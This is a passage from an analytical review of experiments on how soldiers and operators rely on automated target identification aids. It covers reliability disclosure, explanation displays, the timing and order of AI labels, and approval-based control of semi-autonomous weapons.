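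Kogler thinks that in poor light the soldiers misused the 60% aid by relying on it and shooting friends for whom it wrongly returned "unknown". His figures only weakly support this. The aid failed to recognise 24 friends at each light level. No soldier shot more than two friends in a run with the aid, as one would expect if they spared everyone it identified as a friend. If they did, they shot 71% of the unrecognised friends in the worst light, compared with 68% of all friends when they had no aid. The percentages were 50 and 37 in the middle light level, and 38 and 33 in the best. So the aid protected the friends it recognised and left the others at about the same risk as without it, or perhaps slightly more.

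Before each run, Kogler told every soldier how reliable the aid was. His experiment therefore shows that a more reliable aid reduces friendly fire, but it cannot show the effect of telling soldiers how reliable it is.

### Response bias

Answering that requires a measure of reliance. If a soldier shoots more friends with one aid than with another, he may have become worse at telling friends from enemies, or merely readier to shoot. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of enemies he shoots and *F* the share of friends. The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(90%) is 1.28. Then

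sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

response bias = −½ × (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*))

Sensitivity is the ability to tell the two groups apart. On this scale, a negative response bias means readiness to shoot and a positive one means reluctance.

In *Trust and reliance on an automated combat identification system* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands used response bias as a measure of reliance. For any aid, one can calculate the bias that would give the best results and compare it with how people behave. When the reply is "unknown", the best value is

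ln(friends per enemy among the "unknowns" × cost of shooting a friend relative to sparing an enemy) / sensitivity

Take a soldier who, after an "unknown" reply, shoots 90% of enemies and 20% of friends. His sensitivity is 2.12 and his bias is −0.22. If friends and enemies are equally common and every enemy produces "unknown", the best values are:

| Friends the aid recognises | Best bias if both errors are equally bad | Best bias if shooting a friend is ten times as bad |
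|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.43 | +0.65 |
| 90% | −1.08 | 0 |

A better aid should make the operator more willing to shoot at an "unknown", because fewer friends remain in that group. If he behaves the same way with both aids, he isn't using what he knows about their reliability. Whether he relies on an aid too much or too little depends on how bad it is to shoot a friend compared with failing to shoot an enemy. At −0.22, he is too reluctant to shoot if the two errors are equally bad, and too willing if shooting a friend is ten times as bad. A report that people relied on an aid "appropriately" therefore holds only for the weights the experimenters gave the two errors.

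*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of the Canadian defence project Bryant managed, reports that participants had difficulty estimating how reliable the simulated aid was. Those who thought it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but their trust poorly matched its true accuracy. When the experimenters told participants the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. This is the best evidence that disclosure helps, but it comes from a computer simulation in which the reliability figure given to participants was true by design.

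People understandably struggle to work out reliability for themselves. Suppose an operator sees ten alerts and learns after each one whether it was correct. An aid that is right 70% of the time will get at least eight of the ten right in 38% of such runs, while an aid that is right 90% of the time will get eight or fewer right in 26%. Ten alerts are often too few to tell the two aids apart, and in real operations the operator may never learn which alerts were correct.

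A small trial with serving US Army drone operators is consistent with this. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) gave 22 operators an hour-long simulated mission with a target identification system. Its alerts were right 90% of the time for half of them and 70% for the other half. Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, though answers to some individual questions did differ, such as whether the operator would believe the system over themselves when unsure. The gap was widest among the most tired operators, who had come to the laboratory after more than 12 hours on duty. But dividing 22 people by system and by three levels of fatigue leaves fewer than four per group on average, so that pattern needs testing in a larger study. The published results are also about trust and don't show whether the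 operators accepted the right alerts.

### Same accuracy, different mistakes

Even a true overall figure leaves out which way the aid errs. Imagine two aids that each look at 1,000 vehicles, 200 of them targets, and make 100 mistakes:

| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Marks 100 harmless vehicles | Leaves 100 targets unmarked |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |
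| Marked vehicles that are targets | 200 of 300 (67%) | 100 of 100 |
| Unmarked vehicles that are harmless | 700 of 700 | 800 of 900 (89%) |

The operator should check the first aid's marks and can ignore the rest of the road, but she should accept the second aid's marks and search the rest. She can't tell which to do if she knows only that an aid is "90% accurate".

*The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) compared the effects of false alarms and misses in a simulated armoured vehicle. Participants worked as gunners while also looking after a ground robot and answering messages. A cueing system pointed out targets with a visual signal or a vibration, and it was prone either to false alarms or to misses. False alarms did more harm to participants who rated themselves good at controlling their attention, and misses did more harm to those who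 rated themselves poor at it. One plausible reason is that people who switch easily between tasks can search for targets the system misses, while the others depend on the cues. A designer therefore cannot assume that the same kind of error is less harmful for every gunner.

Earlier research had suggested that frequent false alarms make people less willing to act on alerts, while frequent misses make them keep checking when there is no alert, which takes time from their other work. Chen and Terrence cite conflicting results, including a study in which false alarms caused both problems, presumably because people stopped trusting the whole system.

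A widely used rule of thumb comes from a meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon, which found that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than none. This limit is an average over very different tasks, and Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, cautions that it needs more study before anyone applies it to finding and identifying targets. Kogler's results support this caution. His "60%" aid was below the limit but still more than halved the number of friends shot, because its most important reply was never wrong. In later work on augmented reality for soldiers, which overlays cues on what they see, Monfort found that the effect of unreliable cues on performance depended on the type of error, and that the cues impaired some parts of the task but not others.

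Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* describes Canadian experiments in which soldiers learned before the task how reliable an automatic target detector was and how likely it was to detect a soldier as opposed to a civilian. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, said that participants who knew of the detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. Detection was much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it was biased.

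The first of these results is less reassuring than it sounds. If a detector too often labels people as soldiers, its "soldier" label is weaker evidence, and a well-informed user should give it less weight. Someone who hears "this system tends to find soldiers" and reports more soldiers has mistaken the warning for a reason to expect them. A briefing could avoid this by stating the consequence directly, for example that one in three of the system's marks on this road is wrong and that it rarely misses anything.

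### Comparing the formats

One overall figure is the simplest format, and the Canadian experiment on disclosure supports using it where the aid's reliability is stable. People also respond to much vaguer statements, as the West Point cadets did when they read that an adviser had undergone extensive testing. If a military unit passed on a manufacturer's figure of 92%, measured on a test set without decoys, that figure would probably raise its operators' reliance as much as an accurate one would.

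A reliability figure for present conditions avoids some of that danger, but only if the operator can act on it. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) describes a first-person computer simulation in which 24 people used a hand-held map that showed where friendly soldiers were. When the positions lagged by ten seconds, participants shot significantly more friendly soldiers, whether or not they knew about the delay.

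An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests why. Another 24 people did the task with no aid, with the map and with a rifle-mounted device whose blue light meant "friend". Both aids reduced the shooting of friends, and neither was clearly better. With the map, people were also readier to shoot, whereas they were reluctant with the rifle device or no aid. They may have treated anyone missing from the map as an enemy, which works while the map is current. If the map is ten seconds late, a friend walking at 1.5 metres a second can be 15 metres from his symbol, and knowing the delay doesn't tell the user which figure on the street the symbol belongs to. A circle around the symbol, with a radius equal to the distance a person could have walked in that time, would show where the friend could be. The circle is a proposal, and Bryant and Smith did not test it.

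In a 2011 experiment summarised by Bryant, the same team (Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson) compared two graphics for showing reliability. One dimmed and broke up as reliability fell, and the other showed reliability as a continuous proportion. Each appeared either together with the aid's identification or separately from it. The graphic that broke up improved sensitivity, the ability to tell friends from enemies. People also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability and identification appeared in one place. This makes sense, because a busy operator using an integrated display cannot read the identification without also seeing how reliable it is. For the yellow box around a vehicle, a designer might let the outline break up as the estimated chance of a target falls, instead of printing a percentage in the corner of the screen.

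In another of the team's experiments, changing how a soldier activated the device and received its reply affected trust in the device but generally not reliance on it. A display can therefore get higher trust ratings without changing what people do, which is a reason not to choose between formats by asking users which they trust more.

There is less evidence for using colour to show reliability. The blue light on the Canadian rifle device showed the reply but not how reliable it was, and the experimenters took an unlit lamp to mean "not a friend". In service, an unlit lamp would mean only that no reply had come. A separate signal for "no information", such as a grey light, would at least show operators that the device had checked and received no reply.

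Another risk of using words is that they can change how willing people are to shoot without making them better at telling friends from enemies. In an experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village after reading a short briefing. When the briefing warned of a general threat, they reported hostile contacts more often but did not get significantly better at recognising real enemies, and they wrongly identified slightly more friends and neutral people as hostile. Uncertain cues can have a similar effect. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) sometimes gave simulated friends or enemies features that did not reliably mark their side. Participants stayed equally good at telling the two apart but changed how much evidence they wanted before shooting. They became considerably more cautious when the uncertainty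 concerned friends and slightly readier to shoot when it concerned enemies. A caption like "possible launcher" might likewise make operators more cautious or more aggressive, depending on what they think they are looking for.

A live score for each target is the most promising option, since it could show the operator which of ten boxes to check. Recent evidence is mixed. In the 2026 quiz experiment by Gor and colleagues, players did well with confidence scores, but they also saw explanations, so the scores may not be the reason. Raees and Papangelis's 2026 review found no dependable way to improve appropriate reliance.

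The older combat experiments look more favourable partly because they set an easier problem, in which the aid had a fixed error rate that the experimenters knew. A vision model's confidence score can stay high when its accuracy drops, so a display that made people follow the score would lead them into the model's worst errors. None of the combat identification experiments compared all these formats on one task, and none tested a live score from a modern vision model. For now, the most defensible design is an integrated display that shows the share of the system's marks expected to be correct under current conditions, shows separately how often the system misses targets, and adds the live score only where testers have checked it in similar conditions.

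### Do people ignore numbers under stress?

Some soldiers and designers doubt that reliability information matters in combat. They argue that an operator with four seconds to decide will not stop to think about a percentage, and the tests partly support this.

After each run on Kogler's range, the soldiers rated how much they had relied on the aid and how much on their own eyes. They gave the aid a weight of about 70% when they knew it was perfect and about 60% when they knew it missed two friends in five, a difference that could be due to chance. Visibility mattered far more, with the weight they gave their own eyes falling from just over half in the clearest goggles to under a fifth in the darkest. Their reliance on the aid therefore depended mostly on how well they could see, and very little on the reliability figure they had heard a few minutes earlier.

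Workload seems to have a similar effect. In a 2026 report on military aviators, the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory found that higher mental workload made them more likely to comply with automation, and that their stated trust was not enough to predict how they used it. This compliance is a worse problem than the one the objection describes, because a busy operator may follow the advice and ignore the caveat. In the Australian simulations of lethal decisions, by contrast, people may not have considered the AI's data at all. The two findings are hard to compare because one concerns flying tasks and the other a choice between shooting and holding fire.

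None of these experiments reproduced combat stress. Dzindolet and colleagues tested students with slides, and the Canadian team used computer simulations, one of them built on a commercial shooting game. Kogler's soldiers had real rifles and time pressure but did not come under fire. The Canadian team planned a field test, and Bryant looked at a 2008 exercise at a Florida air base. He found that the team could not measure the decisions they cared about there, because the forward air controllers, whose judgements mattered most, were helping to run the exercise instead of taking part in it. Organisers of other exercises were reluctant to change their training plans for an experiment, and the team dropped the test.

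If operators cannot use a percentage in the last four seconds, their commander can use it before the shift. A commander who knows that a third of the marks on a certain road are wrong can order operators not to approve a target there on the system's label alone. The display can then withhold the approval button for that road until the operator has opened a second image. The operator only has to look at the vehicle and doesn't have to interpret the percentage.

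## Showing reasons and evidence

An operator can't tell from a score of 0.81 whether the vehicle under the trees has a launch rail or a hose. Many designers therefore want the system to explain its output, but they use "explanation" for three different aids, each helping with a different decision.

A reason explains a single output, for example "launcher, because of the long tube and the raised rail", and could help the operator decide whether to accept that label. A record lets people trace how the output arose, including which sensor took the image and when, which version of the model processed it and who edited the label afterwards. This is usually called traceability. It could help the operator decide whether two reports are independent, or whether a label came from a machine or a colleague. On the *Vincennes*, a record attached to the track could have shown that a shipmate had supplied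 the F-14 identification. A general understanding of the system covers how it works, what its developers trained it on and where it fails. This could help a unit decide whether to use the system on a particular road at all, and the operator in the school bus example lacked it. "Transparency" is a looser word that can cover all three.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) found that research on explaining AI had focused mostly on developers and far less on people using AI in practical settings. The committee wanted systems to make their limits visible to users. It also called for regular audits of data and models and a shared store of incident reports, to give users and investigators records they could trace. At the time, it knew of no organised military effort to document how well datasets and models suited their purpose.

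### The argument for reasons

Showing operators the reasons for a machine's output can help them tell right outputs from wrong ones. For this to work, the stated reasons must reveal how the model actually produced the output, and operators must be able to judge those reasons and have time to do so. Brookings argues instead that an operator who doesn't understand a machine's decision will probably trust it less and act more slowly. That is a weaker argument for showing reasons, because more trust helps only when the machine is right.

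### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Heatmaps are a common way to explain an image model's answer. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, made theirs by blacking out a small square of the picture, measuring how much the model's score for its answer changed, then moving the square along and repeating. The map highlights the areas where the score changed most.

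This tests what the model responds to, but the program records only the size of each change, so a patch that counted against the label looks the same as one that counted for it. The map also doesn't show what the model took the patch to be. It would probably highlight the cylinder whether the model had correctly recognised a missile or mistaken a water tank for one.

Reasons written by a language model are easier to read but harder to tie to the output, because the model can write them after it has chosen an answer and they may not have led to it. For one set of visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, for the best answer and a few lines of logic. It had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so they added the counts to the prompt. Without the counts, the model could presumably have written an equally fluent explanation based on wrong ones.

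The link is weaker still if a vision model supplies the label and a separate language model writes the reasons. Unless the language model receives information from inside the vision model, it can only describe what it finds in the image or guess at the vision model's reasons. Developers can check a stated reason by removing what it refers to. If the summary cites a launch rail, they can paint the rail out of the image and run the vision model again. If the score stays at 0.81, the label did not depend on the rail. They would need to test many images and run controls with similar patches painted elsewhere, because the painting itself can change the score.

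A reason that fails this check may still be useful. A launch rail in the picture is evidence of a launcher even if the model didn't use it. To decide on one strike, the operator mostly needs evidence about the vehicle. An accurate account of what the model's output was based on matters more for predicting which vehicles it will misidentify.

### The Army's transparency model

The most relevant military experiments use the US Army's situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues published in 2014. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, describes the model's three levels. Level 1 shows what the machine is doing or proposing. Level 2 adds its reasons, including the constraints it took into account, and level 3 adds the outcome it predicts and how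 uncertain that prediction is. The levels match the three parts of situation awareness that Endsley's freeze probes measure. A display doesn't have to include all three. Chen's team suggested that an operator short of time might need only the proposal and the predicted outcome, though nobody had tested this when Bhaskara wrote.

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and a planning program recommended plan A, with plan B as the alternative. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, plan A was the wrong choice because the program did not account for outside information such as intelligence reports or the commander's intent.

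The basic display showed only the plan. A second display added the factors behind it, such as speed, coverage and vehicle capabilities, in a text box and a segmented wheel. The third also showed uncertainty, using see-through symbols and short statements, for instance that the effect of fog on speed was unknown.

Chan's (2017) master's thesis, *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain*, applied the same model to a task closer to targeting. Twenty-seven staff of the Australian defence science organisation classified ships as friendly, neutral or suspect. A program used data from a drone to recommend an identity for each ship, and was right 70% of the time. Its basic display already marked each of three criteria green, yellow or red. The fuller displays added written reasons and then projections.

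The next table gives both sets of results. The last column combines *c* and *r* using the share of right recommendations in each experiment:

| Experiment and display | Right advice accepted (*c*) | Wrong advice corrected (*r*) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles: plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Vehicles: with reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Vehicles: with reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |
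| Ships: basic | 84% | 83% | 84% |
| Ships: with reasons | 94% | 76% | 88% |
| Ships: with reasons and projections | 98% | 81% | 93% |

In the vehicle experiment, showing reasons improved both *c* and *r*, and the uncertainty display mainly helped people reject bad plans. Neither workload nor response time increased. These results are about as good as a designer could hope for, but the program was right in only five of eight missions. If both kinds of error were equally bad and *c* and *r* stayed the same, people using even the best display would have done more harm than good by overseeing a program that was more than about 88% accurate.

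The ship experiment is less encouraging about errors. Reasons and projections increased acceptance of right advice, but the changes in *r* were small enough to be due to chance. Each participant saw only six wrong recommendations per display, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Overall, participants became better at telling right advice from wrong and more willing to accept advice.

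Both experiments also assumed the first premise. Bhaskara points out that the information behind the vehicle program's recommendations was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. The program made mistakes because it lacked information that people had. In the ship experiment, too, participants could see the ship's own radar and the identification data that vessels broadcast, which the program did not have. In that situation, a list of the program's reasons shows the operator what it has left out. A vision model that labels a water tank as a missile makes a different kind of mistake. It has misread the image, and a reason based on the same misreading will support the wrong label.

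### Reasons that make everything more acceptable

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested people on three datasets with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI's advice did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations of that advice did not improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

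Such an effect can look like an improvement. Suppose explanations raise acceptance of both right and wrong outputs by *x* percentage points. On a task with two possible answers, the team's accuracy then changes by

*a* × *x* − (1 − *a*) × *x* = (2*a* − 1) × *x*

When a model is right 90% of the time, accepting its advice ten percentage points more often raises accuracy by eight points, even though people have become no better at spotting errors. This may be why, as Bansal and colleagues observe, earlier studies found benefits from explanations only when the AI alone beat both the human and the team. In targeting, the same extra acceptance does slightly more harm than good if a wrongful strike is weighted ten times as heavily as a missed launcher, as it was earlier.

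*Comparing levels and types of situational awareness* (Daronnat, 2022), an online experiment with 180 people, similarly found that explaining what the program was doing improved performance, while explaining why it was doing it increased trust.

### Different tasks, different support

The 2026 study by Cohen and colleagues suggests that the value of reasons depends on the task. In their first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw either a heatmap or written reasons. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the AI's answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation. An operator who responded the same way would feel surer about a strike after seeing the explanation without having judged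 the target any better.

Two larger experiments, with 100 and 80 students, compared kinds of support on harder visual puzzles and on logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten. To correct a wrong answer, participants had to reject it and find the right one:

| Shown with the AI's answer | Visual: right accepted | Visual: wrong corrected | Logic: right accepted | Logic: wrong corrected |
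|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons from a language model | 84% | 16% | 89% | 48% |
| A probability for every option | 76% | 38% | 55% | 35% |

On the visual puzzles, the probabilities seemed to help people recover from errors, but the differences between the kinds of support were not statistically significant. On the logic questions, the written reasons worked best. Participants who saw them got 73% right, compared with 49% for those who saw only the AI's answer, and were the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%. The probabilities helped little on these questions, partly because the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers.

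One plausible explanation is that people can check a written argument against a written question line by line, but have to translate a paragraph about shapes back into a picture. The experiments also used different models, so the task may not explain the whole difference. Even with the best support, participants left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

If the pattern holds, an interface should show visual evidence for a vision model's label on a drone image, while written reasons are more useful when an officer has to decide whether five intelligence reports support a conclusion. But the pattern comes from students solving puzzles, which is very different from either task, and newer models may write better reasons.

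People who judge an output by the reasons given for it can also reject correct outputs. Brookings describes a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that bystanders thought was a mistake until it turned the match in the program's favour. An operator who rejects every label whose reason looks odd will miss some real launchers.

### Time to read

The evidence is mixed on whether fuller displays slow people down. Mercado's participants took no longer with them. A replication described in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) again found the best performance with the fullest display, but people needed more time. The same paper describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty improved target classification but slowed decisions and increased workload. In *Deciphering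 Automation Transparency*, however, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that people made faster decisions when they had more of the additional information.

Chan found that the fuller displays slowed participants when they rejected wrong advice, but not when they correctly accepted advice. Taking longer makes sense when the advice is wrong. An average response time would hide this difference, and testers who recorded only the average could not distinguish participants who read the display quickly from those who did not read it.

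None of this shows that operators in a busy targeting cell would have time to check the reasons they are shown, and a reason they can't check in time is of little use. In 2017 Bhaskara still listed time pressure and extra workload as conditions that researchers needed to test.

### One target, two cards

Designers can give the operator reasons, or they can give direct access to the evidence and let the operator draw the conclusion. Here are two invented cards for the vehicle under the trees:

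| Part of the card | Card with reasons | Card with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Launcher, high confidence" | Launcher 0.81, truck 0.14. No category for water tankers |
| Image | A small crop of the vehicle | The full frame, with zoom, and a second angle |
| Date | Not shown | "Image is 40 minutes old. Vehicle may have moved" |
| Reports | "Consistent with recent reporting" | One informant saw a launcher (two feeds repeat this). An engineer unit reports water deliveries on this road |
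| Grounds | "Long cylinder on a truck chassis, concealed under trees" | "Cylinder visible. Launch rail not visible from either angle" |

Suppose the vehicle is a water tanker. The first card's statements about its appearance are all true, but they would also be true of a launcher, so an operator who checks them carefully will still accept the label. The second card gives her a competing possibility and a reason to look for hose fittings. But if the vehicle is a launcher, the second card could do harm, because the report of water deliveries might lead her to let it go.

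Stating grounds and uncertainty has more support from tests than any other part of the second card, because of Mercado's results. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, another experiment with unmanned vehicles, also found that people used a 75% reliable aid more accurately when they could see how it had made its calculations. Adding the aid's confidence did not help. But the aids in these experiments evaluated plans, and it is uncertain whether the benefit carries over to a model that analyzes images.

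The visual puzzle results weakly support showing the runner-up label, because people who saw a probability for every option corrected the most errors. The label will help only if the right category is on the model's list and the model doesn't assign nearly all its confidence to a wrong one. No experiment described here tested a warning about missing categories.

The evidence for showing operators conflicting reports is indirect. With only the basic display, Chan's participants caught 83% of the wrong recommendations, probably because the radar and ship data were on the same screen. But every condition included those data, so the experiment cannot show how much they helped.

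The date needs particular care. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a convoy while a program recommended changes of route. When they knew little about the alternative route, seeing a short reason, such as dense fog ahead, led them to accept fewer wrong recommendations. Adding the age of the report, for example "1 hour", removed the benefit. Wright and colleagues think the extra information was ambiguous. A user might have wondered whether the fog had cleared or whether an hour was recent enough to trust. To avoid this ambiguity, the evidence card states what the report's age implies, but that wording is untested.

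It is also only plausible that showing the source image helps, although the image seems the most obvious part of the card. None of these experiments compared operators who could open the source image with operators who could not. It may help because the image may contain a detail the model did not use, and a person can look at it without first accepting the model's description. Any benefit would depend on the operator's skill at recognising vehicles and on an image sharp enough to show a hose.

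Gegoff and colleagues found that extra information improved participants' decisions only when it came with a recommendation, so designers should not assume that evidence works best alone. The researchers had expected the information to matter more without a recommendation, and participants did seem to examine it more closely then. In a second experiment by Wright and colleagues, once participants had information about both routes, the program's reasons had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more.

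A language model could fill in either card. In the first, it may turn one informant's report into "consistent with recent reporting" and omit the engineer unit's message. The summary would still read well and contain nothing false. For the second card, designers could require each sentence to link to the image or report it rests on, and software could list any report the summary leaves out. The operator could then open the engineer unit's message before deciding, although the links would not prove that the stated reasons produced the label.

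## Order, time and the meaning of human approval

After choosing what evidence to put on a target card, designers must decide when the operator sees the machine's label. Maven's yellow box appears on the video, so the operator sees the label before forming a view. An interface could instead show the plain video and prompt the operator to identify the vehicle before revealing the label. It could also hide the label until the operator presses a button.

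### Who answers first

An operator who reads the label "launcher" before seeing the vehicle looks for a launch rail, and in poor light she can mistake a hose for one. If she has already looked at the vehicle and recognised the hose, she would have to change her mind to accept the label.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested different sequences on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing another, much as a vision model might mislabel a vehicle that is not on its list.

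Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it. Buçinca and colleagues call the last three arrangements cognitive forcing, a term from medicine for measures such as checklists that interrupt a quick judgement. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The bottom row is estimated from the other two.

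| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, but people without any AI still did far better. Forcing did not improve the overall score, apparently because people also made less use of the AI's right suggestions. If the estimates are accurate, forcing raised the share of right answers by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by five when the AI was right. If both kinds of error are equally bad, forcing would help overall only when the AI is right less than 79% of the time. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, that threshold rises to about 97%. The five-point loss is uncertain because the overall scores did not differ significantly.

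The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment cannot show which sequence is best. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reviews related research and warns that too much disruption can raise mental load and lower performance. A targeting officer with a long queue may type the first answer that comes to mind to get to the next screen.

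Answering first can also entrench a mistake. Cohen and colleagues looked at 206 trials of their visual puzzles in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. They found that each extra point of the student's confidence, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, after adjusting for whether the student and the AI were right. A student with an even chance of switching would have a 37% chance if one point more confident, and a 25% chance if two points more confident. An operator who has confidently logged "launcher" may likewise dismiss an AI's correct label of "truck". *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate before seeing a language model's output, but leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or reinforces a wrong first view.

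The form where the operator commits to a judgement should therefore include a "cannot tell" option. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people withhold judgement less often when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them withhold judgement more often, but still less often than people without advice. In targeting, withholding judgement usually means asking for another image, which is the right response when the image of a tanker is blurred.

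The West Point cadets whom Kahn and colleagues tested always answered before seeing the AI's advice. Their 8.3% rate of switching to wrong advice may therefore underestimate how often operators would accept it if the display showed the AI's label on the picture from the start.

A unit could also keep the two judgements separate. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, had a person and an AI judge each case independently and brought in a second person only if the two disagreed. On all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, this beat the usual arrangement in which a person accepts or rejects the AI's advice. The researchers attribute the result to people's limited ability to tell right advice from wrong.

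Suppose the people are right 80% of the time, the machine is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On a choice between two answers, the first person and the machine agree correctly on 72 cases in 100 and wrongly on two. A second person decides the 26 cases where they disagree and gets about 21 right, which brings the total to 93%. This requires 26 extra looks per 100 targets. The gain is smaller if the same conditions, such as haze, mislead both the people and the machine.

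### One second's delay

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with a much shorter pause, funded by Britain's defence laboratory. Seventeen people in virtual-reality headsets watched the view from a simulated drone in poor light. When an object appeared, a mark around it turned red if the AI classified it as a target and blue if not. Participants had 2.5 seconds to give their own answer. The colour appeared instantly in some blocks, where it was right 78% of the time, and after 0.9 to 1.6 seconds in others, where it was right 90% of the time.

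When the AI was wrong, participants got 50.2% right with instant advice and 61.1% with delayed advice. When it was right, they scored 87.1% and 90.3%. Combining these figures with each AI's reliability gives overall scores of about 79% and 87%. If the instant AI had also been 90% reliable and people had behaved the same way, participants using it would have scored 83%, so about half of the difference comes from the delayed AI's higher reliability. Even with the delay, participants did worse than the 90% the AI would have scored alone.

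Baker and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to people having time to form their own impression. But the two systems differed in reliability as well as timing. Some participants may also have pressed the button before the delayed colour appeared, in which case there was no wrong advice to follow. The paper reports no decision times, so readers can't rule this out or tell how much the delay slowed decisions. It also describes the workload as high throughout in one passage and as alternating between low and high in another. The result justifies a larger experiment that changes only the timing.

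In the same study, Baker and colleagues combined the individual answers into simulated teams of eight. After wrong instant advice, the teams were right only 74% of the time because their members had tended to make the same mistakes, compared with 100% after wrong delayed advice. So in a chain of approval, five officers who sign off a target after seeing the same label do not provide five independent checks.

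### Stating a condition or commanding an action

A status display describes a situation, such as "resembles a launcher, rail not visible". A command display tells the operator what to do, such as "engage". The command also includes a judgement that acting is worth the risk, and the operator cannot see how the software or its developers made that judgement.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared status displays with command displays in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). Twenty-seven pilots flew simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display, which told them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, and command displays did more harm than status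 displays. Sarter and Schroeder preferred status displays unless the aid was perfectly reliable.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports a more recent, non-military experiment that compared recommendations with support that helps people weigh possible answers themselves. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence before saying yes than people with no support, and the amount they needed fell further between training and the test. The other form of support caused no such shift, but it took longer, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9. If the result carried over to targeting, recommendations would make operators more willing to call a vehicle a launcher without making them better at recognising one.

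Commands suit some emergencies. An airliner's collision-avoidance system commands the pilot to climb or descend because only seconds remain, and the systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that they don't both climb. Defending a ship against incoming missiles is closer to that case than deciding whether to attack the parked vehicle is. In the second case, the command "engage" saves the operator a few seconds at most and takes her attention away from whether the vehicle is a launcher.

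### Approval and veto

Semi-autonomous weapons strike only if the operator approves, while operator-supervised weapons strike unless the operator vetoes. If a distracted or overloaded operator fails to respond, a semi-autonomous weapon therefore holds fire and an operator-supervised one goes ahead with the strike.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared both rules with manual control by having people supervise simulated drones searching for targets. Approval had some clear advantages over the other two. Olson and Sarter showed in *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems* (2001) that approval can still fail. In simulated descents, 30 airline pilots received air traffic control instructions that contained incompatible goals or that the cockpit automation carried out wrongly. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and let the automation go ahead.

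A heavy workload can itself weaken supervision. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight towards urgent new targets. Their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with eight or 12. Performance tended to fall once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. The experiment did not vary the quality of the machine's advice, so it cannot show how often a tired operator would approve a bad target.

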